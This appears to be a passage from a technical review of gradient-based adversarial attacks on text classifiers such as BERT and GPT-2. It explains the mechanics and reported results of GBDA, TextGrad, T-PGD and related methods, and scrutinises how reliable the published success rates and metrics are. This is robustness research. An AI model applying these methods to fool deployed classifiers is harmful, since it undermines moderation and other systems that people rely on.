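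Both penalties are soft constraints, so GBDA may accept a very poor replacement if it lowers the margin loss enough. TextFooler, by contrast, rejects any synonym that falls below its similarity threshold. Guo and colleagues set no perturbation budget and don't report how many tokens the attack changed.

### The starting point

Every weight starts at 0 except the original token's weight at each position, which starts at a constant C. Guo and colleagues used 12 or 15. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the original token starts with this probability:

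e^C / (e^C + 30,521)

For C = 12, that is 162,755 / (162,755 + 30,521), or about 0.84. For C = 15, it is about 0.99. The choice makes a large difference once the attacker draws a complete sentence:

| | C = 12 | C = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of keeping a given token | 0.842 | 0.991 |
| Expected changes in a 43-token sentence | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the whole sentence is unchanged | less than 0.1% | 67% |

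With C = 12, an average draw replaces about seven tokens with random ones before any optimisation. The search then has to undo most of these replacements as well as find useful ones. The penalties help undo them, because random tokens are both surprising and unlike the originals.

The blends used in the search are noisier still. By a rough calculation for a temperature of 1, the original token typically makes up about 93% of its blend when C is 15, but only about 40% when C is 12. With C = 12, each of the other 30,521 tokens usually contributes very little, but together they outweigh the original, so the first gradients measure the classifier's response to an input quite far from the text under attack.

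A higher C keeps the starting text cleaner but widens the gap in weight that every replacement must close. Guo and colleagues adjusted the weights with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its own gradients, so even an improbable token with a tiny gradient can catch up. At their learning rate of 0.3, a weight can move by roughly 0.3 per iteration. If the original token's weight falls while a replacement's rises, the replacement can overtake it in 20 to 25 iterations, well within the attack's 100.

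### Results against BERT

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts for each task. At every iteration they drew 10 sets of blends, averaged the loss and updated the table. After 100 iterations they drew up to 100 real sentences and stopped at the first one that the victim model misclassified. This took about 20 seconds per text.

The results changed slightly between the preprint of April 2021 and the conference paper of November 2021. Each result in the table below gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, then the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts, computed with the Universal Sentence Encoder. DBPedia is another topic-classification dataset. The attack altered only one sentence of each MNLI pair at a time.

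| Dataset | Accuracy before | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% / 0.82 | 3.5% / 0.80 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% / 0.92 | 1.8% / 0.96 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% / 0.92 | 4.4% / 0.94 |
| DBPedia | 99.2% | 7.1% / 0.80 | 7.1% / 0.80 |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 84.6% | 10.2% / 0.92 | 11.3% / 0.86 |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 84.6% | 7.1% / 0.87 | 5.5% / 0.82 |

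The preprint's figures correspond to success rates of about 97% on AG News and IMDB and 95% on Yelp. The conference paper doesn't explain why its figures differ, but the differences are too small to affect the overall finding. They suggest that a one-percentage-point gap between two attacks means little.

GBDA reduced accuracy further than BERT-Attack on AG News and IMDB, but it needs white-box access. Guo and colleagues say that they ran the older attacks on the same classifiers as GBDA. However, their IMDB figures for BERT-Attack, 11.4% accuracy and 454 queries, are identical to those in the original BERT-Attack paper, where the classifier's accuracy before the attack was 90.9%, compared with 93.0% in the GBDA paper. They probably copied these figures instead of running the attack again, which would mean that the two attacks were tested on different IMDB classifiers.

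Some of the attack's success may also come from the 100 draws, especially with C = 12. If only 3% of the sentences from a table fool the victim model, the attacker still has about a 95% chance of finding one in 100 draws. Low accuracy under attack therefore doesn't mean that a typical sentence from the table is adversarial, though this doesn't hinder an attacker who can test sentences on the victim model. A useful control, which Guo and colleagues don't report, would be to draw 100 sentences from the starting table, before any optimisation, and count how many texts this breaks.

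On IMDB, the released code truncates every review to 256 tokens. The average review has about 215 words, and many words take more than one token, so the attack and the classifier often work on only the first part of a review. This applies to the classifier both before and after the attack. If the published results used this setting, they apply to truncated reviews.

The conference paper adds a test with human readers. Annotators saw two pieces of text from Yelp, one of them altered to fool BERT, and had 10 seconds to pick the altered one. Over more than 3,000 samples, they picked correctly 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. If annotators guessed whenever they noticed nothing, they recognised about half of GBDA's altered texts, despite an average similarity score above 0.9. The test didn't measure whether the altered reviews still expressed the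 same opinion.

### With and without the fluency penalty

To show the effect of the fluency penalty, Guo and colleagues attacked AG News items with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. The victim model in these examples was GPT-2, fine-tuned as a classifier.

One item reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. GPT-2 correctly classified it as world news, and both versions of the attack changed this to business:

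| Original | With the fluency penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| closer to Brussels | closer to Brussels | closer to Uber |
| The European Commission | The eurozone Union | Thecom Commission |
| accession talks with Turkey | accession talks with Barcelona | accessrage negotiations with Turkey |

Without the penalty, the attack swaps pieces of words freely. In one example, it kept "access", replaced the next piece with "rage" and produced a word that doesn't exist. A language model assigns "rage" a very low probability after "access", so the penalty discourages such combinations. In another example, the attack produced "REUTERSrow" and "Yug Holo" without the penalty, and changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers" with it.

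The penalty clearly produces more readable text in the two published comparisons, but Guo and colleagues give no perplexity figures for either version, so the average improvement is unknown. The penalty also does little to preserve the original meaning. "Barcelona" fits grammatically after "talks with", but it makes the news item absurd. A reader would probably still classify the item as world news, so the attack may fairly count as a success, but only because the label doesn't depend on which country is negotiating.

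GBDA's replacements can also break the grammar. One published example of a successful attack on MNLI changed "There isn't a fair representation" to "There isn also a fair representation". This makes it unclear whether the sentence is still negative, and the correct answer depends on that. The example also contradicts Guo and colleagues' observation that GBDA's replacements keep the original part of speech even though no rule requires it.

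### What the method cannot do

GBDA can only replace tokens, because its table has a fixed number of rows and inserting or deleting a token would change that number and shift every later position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't extend easily to these operations and that this may make the results less natural. For example, if the original word has two tokens, the attack has to fill both positions, even if the best replacement has only one. CLARE's results suggest that the restriction also lowers the success rate, since CLARE successfully attacked many more AG News items when it could insert and merge tokens as well as replace them.

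The table also treats positions as independent once the search is over. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work at a pair of positions and the table gives each word a probability of 0.5, half of the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The fluency penalty pushes the search towards one city, but the table cannot record that two words belong together. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this limitation.

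The tokens can also change when the attacker writes them out as ordinary text. GBDA might choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the victim's tokenizer may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". The model then receives different embeddings from those the attack selected. Guo and colleagues report that such errors affect around 2% of tokens and that the altered texts generally still fool the model. An attacker can also keep sampling until a sentence splits back into the chosen tokens.

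The reported results account for this problem. Before counting a success, the code converts each sample to text, tokenises it again and gives the new tokens to the victim model, so the low accuracies are for text that someone could submit. The 2% is only a rough figure. For BERT, the code's error count includes the two special tokens that the tokenizer adds to every text, which would contribute almost 5 percentage points on a 43-token item, so the published rate probably comes from longer texts or another model.

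Finally, the table is very large, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. A 43-token sentence needs 43 × 30,522 weights, or about 1.3 million, and a 256-token review needs 7.8 million, about two-thirds the number of parameters in the base version of ALBERT. The attacker discards all these weights before starting on the next text. Guo and colleagues suggest that a smaller table might work as well. Hou and colleagues, who describe GBDA as the closest earlier work to TextGrad, criticise it for needing a lot of computation.

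## 2021 to 2023: changing fewer words and keeping the sentence fluent

Between 2021 and 2023, five other groups published gradient attacks that address weaknesses of GBDA or of earlier gradient attacks. The results come from the groups' own tests on models that predate ModernBERT.

### The block-sparse attack

An attacker can avoid searching through combinations of words by changing the embeddings directly. But the attacker then needs a way to turn the altered embeddings back into text, as *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) points out.

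Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, round each embedding to the nearest real token and use a penalty to keep most tokens unchanged. If r(i) is the change to the embedding of token i and ‖r(i)‖ is its length, the attack minimises:

−(victim's loss) + α × (‖r(1)‖ + ‖r(2)‖ + … + ‖r(n)‖)

A count of changed tokens would have no useful gradient, so the penalty adds up distances. It still discourages small changes to many tokens, because moving a token away from its original embedding improves the attack's objective only if the victim model's loss rises by more than α per unit of distance. Squaring the distances would make the penalty for ten moves of 0.1 a tenth of the penalty for one move of 1, and the attack would tend to shift every token slightly. Without squaring, the two penalties are equal.

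In each iteration, the attack takes a gradient step and then replaces every embedding with that of the token closest to it in cosine similarity. This can leave the attack stuck in a loop. If the step is too short to reach another token, the replacement produces the same sentence, which gives the same gradient. The attack can also cycle through sentences it has already visited.

The solution is a buffer, a list of every sentence reached so far. The attack moves to the rounded sentence only if that sentence isn't on the list. Otherwise it continues from the unrounded embeddings, so small steps add up. Suppose the embeddings of two tokens are 40 degrees apart and each step turns the current one by 8 degrees. Rounding after every step would always return it to 0. Once the original sentence is in the buffer, the embedding reaches 24 degrees after three more steps. This is past the halfway point,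 so it rounds to the new token, which replaces the old one.

The attack starts with a high α, which allows few changes, and lowers α only if that fails. It therefore makes heavier changes only to texts that are harder to attack.

The victim model was GPT-2, fine-tuned as a classifier, so these results are not direct evidence about BERT. Each result below gives GPT-2's accuracy after the attack, then the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

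| Text altered | Accuracy before | Block-sparse attack | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 0.4% / 0.87 | 6.6% / 0.90 |
| MNLI, first sentence | 81.7% | 3.0% / 0.85 | 2.8% / 0.82 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 81.7% | 1.3% / 0.82 | 11.0% / 0.88 |
| Yelp | 97.8% | 1.8% / 0.87 | 2.9% / 0.94 |

Wherever the block-sparse attack lowered accuracy more than GBDA did, GBDA's texts were closer to the originals, so part of the block-sparse attack's gain may come from larger changes in meaning. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also don't compare how many tokens the two attacks changed, so their results don't show that the block-sparse attack changes fewer words than GBDA, although that was its main purpose.

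Changing one word can also change the correct answer. In one MNLI example, the first sentence says that an amphitheatre stages rock concerts in summer. The attack changed "most" to "many" in the claim that most rock concerts take place there, and GPT-2's answer went from neutral to entailment, which some readers would accept. GPT-2's error is clearer in a Yelp example, where a reviewer gave a restaurant five stars for history and 0 for food. When the attack changed the 0 to 1, GPT-2 went from 99.9% confidence in "negative" to 96.5% confidence in "positive".

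### Inserting and deleting words

HotFlip's formula compares the current token with its replacement, so it doesn't cover insertions, which have no current token, or deletions, which have no replacement. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, handled both cases by adding a blank token to the victim model's vocabulary. While fine-tuning the model, they inserted the blank at random positions and left the labels unchanged, so the model learned to ignore it.

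Their attack, VL-Attack, randomly picks one of three operations at each step:

- **Replacement** uses HotFlip's estimate to choose among words that a masked language model proposes.
- **Insertion** tries a blank at every position and estimates how much the loss would rise if a real word took its place.
- **Deletion** estimates the effect of swapping each token for a blank, then removes the most important token.

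The published deletion rule seems to contain a mistake. Replacing a token with a blank changes the loss by about (e(blank) − e(token)) · g under HotFlip's formula. The rule subtracts in the opposite order and picks the largest result, so it would remove the token whose removal lowers the loss the most. The reversed order is probably a misprint, because the attack became weaker when Guo, Zhang and colleagues deleted random tokens instead.

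They compared VL-Attack with a word-level HotFlip on BERT-base, allowing each attack to change at most 30% of the tokens. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy after the attack, then the share of tokens changed.

| | Yelp | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 96.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 85.1% |
| HotFlip | 9.2% / 12.3% | 8.2% / 2.7% | 6.3% / 11.0% | 8.0% / 9.4% |
| VL-Attack | 4.8% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 9.5% | 5.3% / 7.3% |

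On IMDB, 1.3% is only about three tokens in a review of average length. HotFlip also does surprisingly well. Its success rate on MNLI works out at about 91%, compared with the 54% that Hou and colleagues found for the same attack on the same type of model. They set a lower limit of 25% and allowed changes only to the second sentence of each pair, whereas some of VL-Attack's published examples alter the first. These conditions may partly explain HotFlip's poor results in their tests.

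Besides white-box access, VL-Attack requires control over how the victim model is trained, because an ordinary classifier has not been trained with the blank token. However, the finished texts contain no blanks, so an attacker could make them on a surrogate model trained with the token and then try them on another classifier.

Three human judges found that 77% of the altered MNLI texts and 85% of the altered IMDB texts kept their original label, compared with 60% and 73% for HotFlip. Some of the texts are still clumsy. In one, "Rome ceased to be a republic" became "Rome not come to be a republic".

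### T-PGD: letting a language model write the text

The block-sparse attack rounds each embedding separately, so it can choose a token that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2023, first version October 2021), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues use a masked language model for this step instead.

Their attack, T-PGD, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. PGD repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and keeps the total change within a fixed distance of the original. T-PGD computes its gradients on a surrogate BERT and needs only the predicted class from the victim model. It works as follows:

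1. Mask one random word, to vary the starting point, and add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the embeddings through the first layers of the surrogate: 10 layers for SST-2, 11 for MNLI and 7 for AG News.
3. Give the resulting vectors to the output layer that BERT used in pre-training to predict words. This layer picks a token for every position.
4. Send the text to the victim model if it is new and closer to the original than the earlier candidates.
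5. If the text fails, use the surrogate's gradient to adjust the embeddings and try again.

The third step works because BERT's output layer can recover most of the input from the vectors in its middle layers, even after fine-tuning. These vectors also contain information about the surrounding words, which helps the output layer choose tokens that fit. If the resulting text doesn't fool the model, the attack continues from the altered embeddings rather than the embeddings of the chosen tokens, so small steps can add up, as they do with the block-sparse attack's buffer.

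A second loss term rewards embeddings from which the output layer can still reconstruct the original text. Removing this term raised the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 97% to 100%, but it lowered similarity to the originals from 0.92 to 0.79 and made the texts much less fluent.

The table compares T-PGD with BERT-Attack, which had access to the victim's scores. Each cell shows the success rate against BERT, the similarity to the original and the rise in perplexity.

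| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 97.0% / 0.92 / 344 | 94.0% / 0.92 / 297 | 94.5% / 0.75 / 625 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% / 0.81 / 379 | 87.7% / 0.87 / 484 | 81.3% / 0.84 / 431 |

In Yuan and colleagues' tests against BERT on AG News, T-PGD raised perplexity the most of the six attacks, which contradicts their claim that it had the lowest perplexity on that dataset. Its higher success rate there also came with a larger loss of similarity.

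T-PGD was about as successful against RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, another pre-trained model, with success rates of 93.6% to 99.3%. Against XLNet on SST-2, it changed 14.8% of the words, compared with 20.2% for TextFooler and 23.8% for BERT-Attack.

To measure how much the gradient contributes, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient-based changes with random noise that had the same mean and variance. The attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. The gradient therefore matters a lot, but the output layer still produces many texts that fool BERT when given only noise.

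Human judges identified the original sentiment of 68% of the SST-2 texts altered by T-PGD, compared with 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack and 92% of the unaltered texts. T-PGD preserved the meaning better than BERT-Attack, but still lost it in roughly a quarter of the texts that people could otherwise classify.

### SemAttack: choosing the candidates before the search

Another way to protect the meaning is to decide in advance which words the gradient may choose from. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, use three sources of candidates:

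- misspellings of the kind that TextBugger produces
- WordNet synonyms, limited to the most common part of speech
- words that BERT represents in a similar way in the same context.

For the third source, they collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word, ran them through BERT and stored the word's contextual vector from each. The attack computes the vector of a word in the victim's text, finds the nearest stored vectors and keeps the words that appear often among them. This separates the senses of a word, so the attack gives "encountered" for the verb "experienced" and "skilled" for the adjective. Together, the three sources give an average of about 12 candidates per word, compared with 48 for BERT-Attack.

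The attack then minimises the size of the change to the embeddings plus a weighted margin loss. After each gradient step, it replaces every token with the candidate closest to the altered embedding. The original token normally stays unless its embedding has moved closer to another candidate.

The victim was BERT, trained on SNLI and on a version of Yelp with five star ratings. Each cell shows the success rate, then the share of words changed.

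| Attack | Yelp, five ratings | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.5% / 14.9% | 83.3% / 27.0% |
| SemAttack, misspellings only | 42.4% / 4.7% | 21.2% / 13.1% |
| SemAttack, WordNet only | 84.6% / 6.7% | 53.8% / 14.8% |
| SemAttack, BERT's neighbours only | 91.3% / 4.7% | 90.2% / 15.3% |
| SemAttack, all three | 97.6% / 4.3% | 92.6% / 15.6% |

Most of the success comes from BERT's neighbours, especially on SNLI. The 97.6% success rate on Yelp is less impressive than it looks, because an attack counts as successful even if the prediction is off by only one star, and the classifier was right about only 70.6% of unaltered reviews. In a harder test, the attacker had to push the prediction to a chosen end of the scale, usually the opposite one. This worked on 93.8% of reviews but changed 10.2% of the words.

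People chose the correct rating for 93.9% of altered reviews, compared with 95.6% of unaltered ones. But they could choose only between the correct rating and the attacker's target, so the test would miss a change that made a review seem one star lower. People rated the language quality of SemAttack's texts almost the same as BERT-Attack's (3.52 and 3.51 out of 5), so the restrictions don't seem to have made the texts read better.

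### How TextGrad works

TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues, jointly optimises which positions to change and which words to put there. A masked language model first proposes candidates for every position from the unmasked text, as in BERT-Attack. Filters then remove function words, word pieces and antonyms listed in WordNet, and the attack can change only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

TextGrad uses two sets of variables:

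- z(i) is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 if it doesn't.
- u(i, j) is 1 if candidate j is the replacement at position i and 0 otherwise.

The z values must sum to at most k, the perturbation budget, and the u values for each position must sum to 1. During the search, these variables range from 0 to 1 and serve as probabilities. With 50 candidates per position, a 43-token news item needs about 2,200 variables, compared with 1.3 million weights for GBDA.

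**Sampling.** GBDA gives the victim model blends of embeddings during its search. TextGrad instead draws 20 sets of definite choices from the probabilities, so the model reads real tokens. It then computes the gradients as if each choice were a continuous number, and averages them. In terms of embeddings, the input at position i is:

(1 − z(i)) × e(original) + z(i) × e(replacement)

The gradient with respect to z(i) is therefore (e(replacement) − e(original)) · g, the same estimate HotFlip uses. However, TextGrad averages it over sampled texts that already contain other replacements, so it can find changes that only work in combination. The gradient for u(i, j) is multiplied by z(i), so a draw that leaves position i unchanged provides no information about the best replacement there.

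**Projection.** After each gradient step, the probabilities may break the rules, so TextGrad moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the rules. Suppose the budget is one change and the z values after a step are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.9. Subtracting 0.3 from each and raising negative results to 0 gives 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

This limits only the average number of changes, so a single draw can exceed the limit. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is one change, but both positions change in 24% of draws. An attacker who allows only one change has to discard those texts.

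The attack uses the margin loss with κ = 0, which stops influencing the search as soon as a wrong class scores highest. The more common cross-entropy loss would keep steering the search toward a more confident mistake, which usually takes more aggressive and less fluent changes.

**Fluency.** The remaining term adds up the effect of each replacement on the masked language model's loss, weighted by the probabilities:

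sum over i and j of z(i) × u(i, j) × [loss for candidate j − loss for the original token]

Suppose the original word has a loss of 2 and its two candidates have losses of 3 and 7. If the position changes with probability 0.5 and the candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.9. After the attack loss reaches zero, only this penalty remains, so the search can swap an awkward replacement for a more natural one. However, the penalty measures each replacement separately, so it can miss two that clash.

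After 20 gradient steps, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it restarts from new probabilities, up to 10 times. Like GBDA, it cannot insert or delete words.

### TextGrad's results on ordinary models

TextGrad, when allowed to change up to 25% of the words, succeeded against BERT on 93.51% of SST-2 texts, compared with 86.62% for BAE and 85.70% for GBDA, which has no fixed limit. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of TextGrad and then of the best other attack. "Greedy" is the word-by-word search that uses TextGrad's method of finding candidates. BBA is a 2022 attack that needs only the victim model's outputs and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide what to try next.

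| Dataset | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.51 / 87.79 (greedy) | 96.45 / 91.12 (greedy) | 93.51 / 88.47 (greedy) |
| MNLI | 94.08 / 93.37 (GBDA) | 95.44 / 90.43 (greedy) | 94.44 / 88.66 (greedy) |
| RTE | 71.91 / 68.20 (GBDA) | 83.90 / 78.81 (greedy) | 87.41 / 82.52 (greedy) |
| QNLI | 70.48 / 67.95 (greedy) | 68.00 / 63.74 (greedy) | 72.43 / 64.31 (BERT-Attack) |
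| AG News | 74.51 / 74.70 (BBA) | 75.19 / 68.79 (BAE) | 85.12 / 73.25 (greedy) |

TextGrad had a clear lead against RoBERTa and ALBERT, but those comparisons did not include GBDA because its released code supports only BERT. Against BERT, GBDA came closest to TextGrad on MNLI and RTE, trailing by less than a percentage point on MNLI.

Against BERT on AG News, BBA succeeded about as often as TextGrad and produced more fluent texts, with a perplexity of 147 compared with 303. BBA's texts were also more fluent against RoBERTa, but it succeeded less often than TextGrad.

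Restarts explain some of TextGrad's success. Without them, its success rate against BERT fell to 90.27% on SST-2, 91.90% on MNLI, 67.42% on RTE, 65.26% on QNLI and 68.87% on AG News. At those rates it would still lead on SST-2 but would fall behind the best competing attack on the other four datasets. A fairer comparison would give the greedy search several attempts from different starting points too.

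Sampling matters more than restarts. When Hou and colleagues removed sampling as well as restarts, the success rate fell by another 6 to 15 percentage points, to 78.30% on SST-2 and 54.23% on AG News. This supports their decision to compute gradients on real tokens.

The next table shows how success against BERT on SST-2 depends on the budget, in percent.

| Attack | 5% of words | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
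|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 31.56 | 56.78 | 77.73 | 88.74 | 93.51 | 95.81 |
| BAE | 20.11 | 53.60 | 70.46 | 81.31 | 86.62 | 89.03 |
| BERT-Attack | 19.40 | 43.99 | 72.35 | 84.85 | 86.44 | 92.03 |

SST-2 texts average about 17 words, so a 5% budget allows roughly one word to be changed and a 25% budget about four. TextGrad's relative advantage is greatest at 5%, where an attack can't make up for a poor choice of position by changing more words. At 10%, its lead over BAE shrinks to about three points. Rounding could also affect the 5% result, since 5% of 17 words is 0.85, and an attack that rounds this down to zero can't change anything.

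T-PGD's reported success rate of 97.0% on SST-2 is higher than TextGrad's, but neither group compared the two attacks directly, and their results for older attacks differ widely. For example, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 88.7% of AG News texts in tests by Yuan and colleagues, but on 59.4% in tests by Hou and colleagues.

TextGrad's texts were more fluent than the greedy search's, with a perplexity of 266 on SST-2 compared with 428. This comparison favours TextGrad, because TextGrad uses GPT-2 to select its final text and Hou and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

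Fluent adversarial texts often lost their original meaning. Four annotators classified 200 SST-2 texts that had fooled BERT, 100 altered by TextGrad and 100 by BAE. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5% of the TextGrad texts and 39.75% of the BAE texts. SST-2 has only two classes, positive and negative, so the annotators read the opposite sentiment in the rest.

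## How far reported success rates can be trusted

Published success rates for GBDA against BERT on AG News vary widely. Guo and colleagues report about 97% in their preprint. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, measured 98.63% on an ordinary BERT classifier, their baseline for testing a defence. Hou and colleagues measured only 70.28% when they compared GBDA with TextGrad.

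### One attack, three success rates

| | Guo and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.4% | 98.63% | 70.28% |
| BERT classifier | Ready-made, from TextAttack | Their own, 3 passes through the training data | Their own, 5 passes |
| Texts sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | Unknown |
| Similarity weight λ_sim | Tuned between 20 and 200 | Unknown | 200 |
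| Hard limit on changes | None | Unknown | None |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if Hou and colleagues attacked only 100 texts, their result would normally fall within about 9 percentage points of the true rate. The perturbation budget doesn't explain the gap either, because they limited the other attacks to 25% of the words but exempted GBDA.

The similarity weight is a more likely cause. Hou and colleagues chose 200, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues had tried, because lower values produced very poor texts on this dataset. In a news item of 43 equally weighted tokens, replacing one token might lower its best-match similarity from 0.98 to 0.80. The average would then fall by 0.18 / 43, or about 0.004, which would add 0.08 to the loss at a weight of 20 and 0.84 at a weight of 200. If the swap also lowered the margin loss by 0.5, that would outweigh the similarity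 penalty at a weight of 20 but not at 200.

Guo and colleagues saw the same trade-off on AG News when they generated adversarial sentences against GPT-2 and tested them on other models. Higher weights made the changes less aggressive, but the attack then needed more queries to lower accuracy by the same amount.

On MNLI, where Hou and colleagues set the weight to 50, they measured a success rate of 93.37%, close to the roughly 93.5% that the conference version of the GBDA paper implies for attacks on the second sentence. A faulty copy of the attack is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on AG News.

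The classifier may also have mattered. The next table shows the success rates of three attacks on BERT, in percent.

| Attack | SST-2, Yang and colleagues | SST-2, Hou and colleagues | AG News, Yang and colleagues | AG News, Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 98.38 | 85.70 | 98.63 | 70.28 |
| TextFooler | 96.38 | 82.84 | 88.26 | 59.43 |
| BAE | 57.11 | 86.62 | 74.83 | 67.97 |

GBDA and TextFooler both did worse in the tests by Hou and colleagues, by about 13 points each on SST-2 and 28 or 29 points on AG News. Classifiers that are harder to fool would produce this result. But the 25% limit could also have lowered TextFooler's results, since in its original tests it changed an average of 22% of the words in AG News items.

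BAE's results don't fit the idea that some classifiers were harder to attack, because BAE did much better on SST-2 in the tests by Hou and colleagues. Those tests may have used a looser similarity filter, but Hou and colleagues don't report the setting. Yang and colleagues lowered BAE's similarity threshold from 0.93 to 0.7 on AG News but kept the default on SST-2.

None of the three papers reports running GBDA with similarity weights of 20 and 200 on the same BERT classifier, which would show how much the weight matters. Guo and colleagues tuned the safety margin κ between 3 and 10 and used two different starting weights for the original tokens, but neither of the other groups gives the values it used for these settings.

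Yang and colleagues report that BERT's average confidence in its wrong answers on AG News was 95.35% after GBDA and 59.02% after TextFooler. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, whereas GBDA's loss favors further changes until the wrong class leads by a margin of κ. Such confident errors may require heavier editing, but Yang and colleagues give no quality scores for their GBDA texts.

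Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Guo and colleagues, who developed GBDA, count any misclassified text. Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as failed if the altered text falls below a similarity threshold, but they don't specify the threshold. Their GBDA figures for GPT-2 match those in the GBDA preprint, so they probably copied them without applying the threshold. If so, they held their own block-sparse attack to a stricter standard than GBDA.

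### Whether the original label still fits

A changed prediction is an error only if the original label still fits the altered text. The table applies this test to six examples that the attacks' developers published as successes. The first, third and fourth come from GBDA and the others from the block-sparse attack. The last column is a judgment, and readers may disagree with it.

| Dataset and change | Change in prediction | Does the original label still fit? |
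|---|---|---|
| MNLI: "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" | Contradiction to entailment | Probably not |
| MNLI: "Most rock concerts" to "Many rock concerts" | Neutral to entailment | Doubtful |
| MNLI: "loops of worry" to "loops of hell" | Entailment to neutral | Doubtful |
| MNLI: "desert camel" to "desert animal" | Contradiction to entailment | Probably |
| Yelp: "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality" | Negative to positive | Yes |
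| AG News: "Linux" to "PC" | Science and technology to business | Probably |

In the pesticide example, "no assigned value" seems to mean that the official limits in the first sentence don't exist, which explains the label "contradiction". "Varying assigned value" implies that they do exist, so the two sentences no longer contradict each other. The model's new answer, "entailment", may still be wrong, because the first sentence doesn't say that the limits vary, and "neutral" is arguably the best answer. Even so, an attack shouldn't count as a success for moving the model away from a label that no longer applies.

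The concert example is harder to judge. The first sentence suggests that many rock concerts take place in the amphitheatre, but not that most do. A strict reader could insist on "neutral" because the sentence gives no number. GPT-2's 99% confidence in "entailment" was probably too high, but the answer is defensible.

The restaurant review is a much better example of a model error, because the reviewer still tells anyone who wants a tasty meal to go somewhere else.

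Replacing "Linux" with "PC" makes a news item about Motorola's network equipment inaccurate, but most readers would probably still classify it as technology. An altered text can therefore keep its label even if the change makes it factually wrong.

These six examples can't show how often labels change. Developers presumably choose examples that make their attacks look good, so a random sample might contain more doubtful cases.

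### What similarity and fluency scores miss

Human checks are slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out, so most papers use automatic substitutes.

Similarity scores should detect reversed meaning better than a count of changed words, but they usually reflect the whole text, so they may miss a reversal that depends on one word.

Suppose that a score averages the best match for each word in a 20-word review. Unchanged words score 0.98, a good synonym scores 0.85 and an antonym, which often appears in similar contexts, scores 0.80. These values are invented, but they illustrate the problem:

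| Change to the review | Average similarity | Original label still fits |
|---|---|---|
| "great" becomes "excellent" | 0.974 | Yes |
| "great" becomes "terrible" | 0.971 | No |
| Six words become good synonyms | 0.941 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.95 accepts the reversal and rejects the harmless paraphrase. No threshold classifies all three cases correctly, because the reversal scores higher than the paraphrase.

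Perplexity is even less suited to this task, because a language model computes it from the altered text alone. "The film was terrible" is as ordinary a sentence as "The film was great", so its perplexity doesn't show that the attack reversed the original meaning.

Comparing average perplexities can also mislead. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, HotFlip had the lowest perplexity of any attack against RoBERTa on SST-2, at 197, but succeeded only 23.3% of the time. If the average covers only successful texts, as is common, HotFlip's figure comes mostly from texts that were easy to attack. TextGrad's perplexity of 275 would include many harder texts, so the two figures wouldn't be directly comparable.

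Restricting the candidate words helps only if the candidates are good. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the replacements that three methods propose for "on". Synonym embeddings suggest "dates" and the Spanish word "sobre". BERT suggests "concluded" and "scheduled" when "on" is masked, and "off", among other words, when it is visible. Many attacks leave function words alone, but the list shows how loosely these methods define a substitute.

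Because a search favours swaps that reverse the meaning, it tends to find its own filters' mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking the filters directly to see how easily they fail.

Some evidence supports automatic scores. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated texts from HotFlip, TextFooler and the paper's own attack, and their ratings were consistent with the automatic scores for similarity and readability. The workers found TextFooler's texts the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but the paper's own attack preserved sentiment best. The attack whose texts seem closest to the originals is therefore not necessarily the one that best preserves their labels. Agreement about the average quality of three attacks also doesn't show that a score can identify the individual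 texts whose labels changed.

### What human readers found

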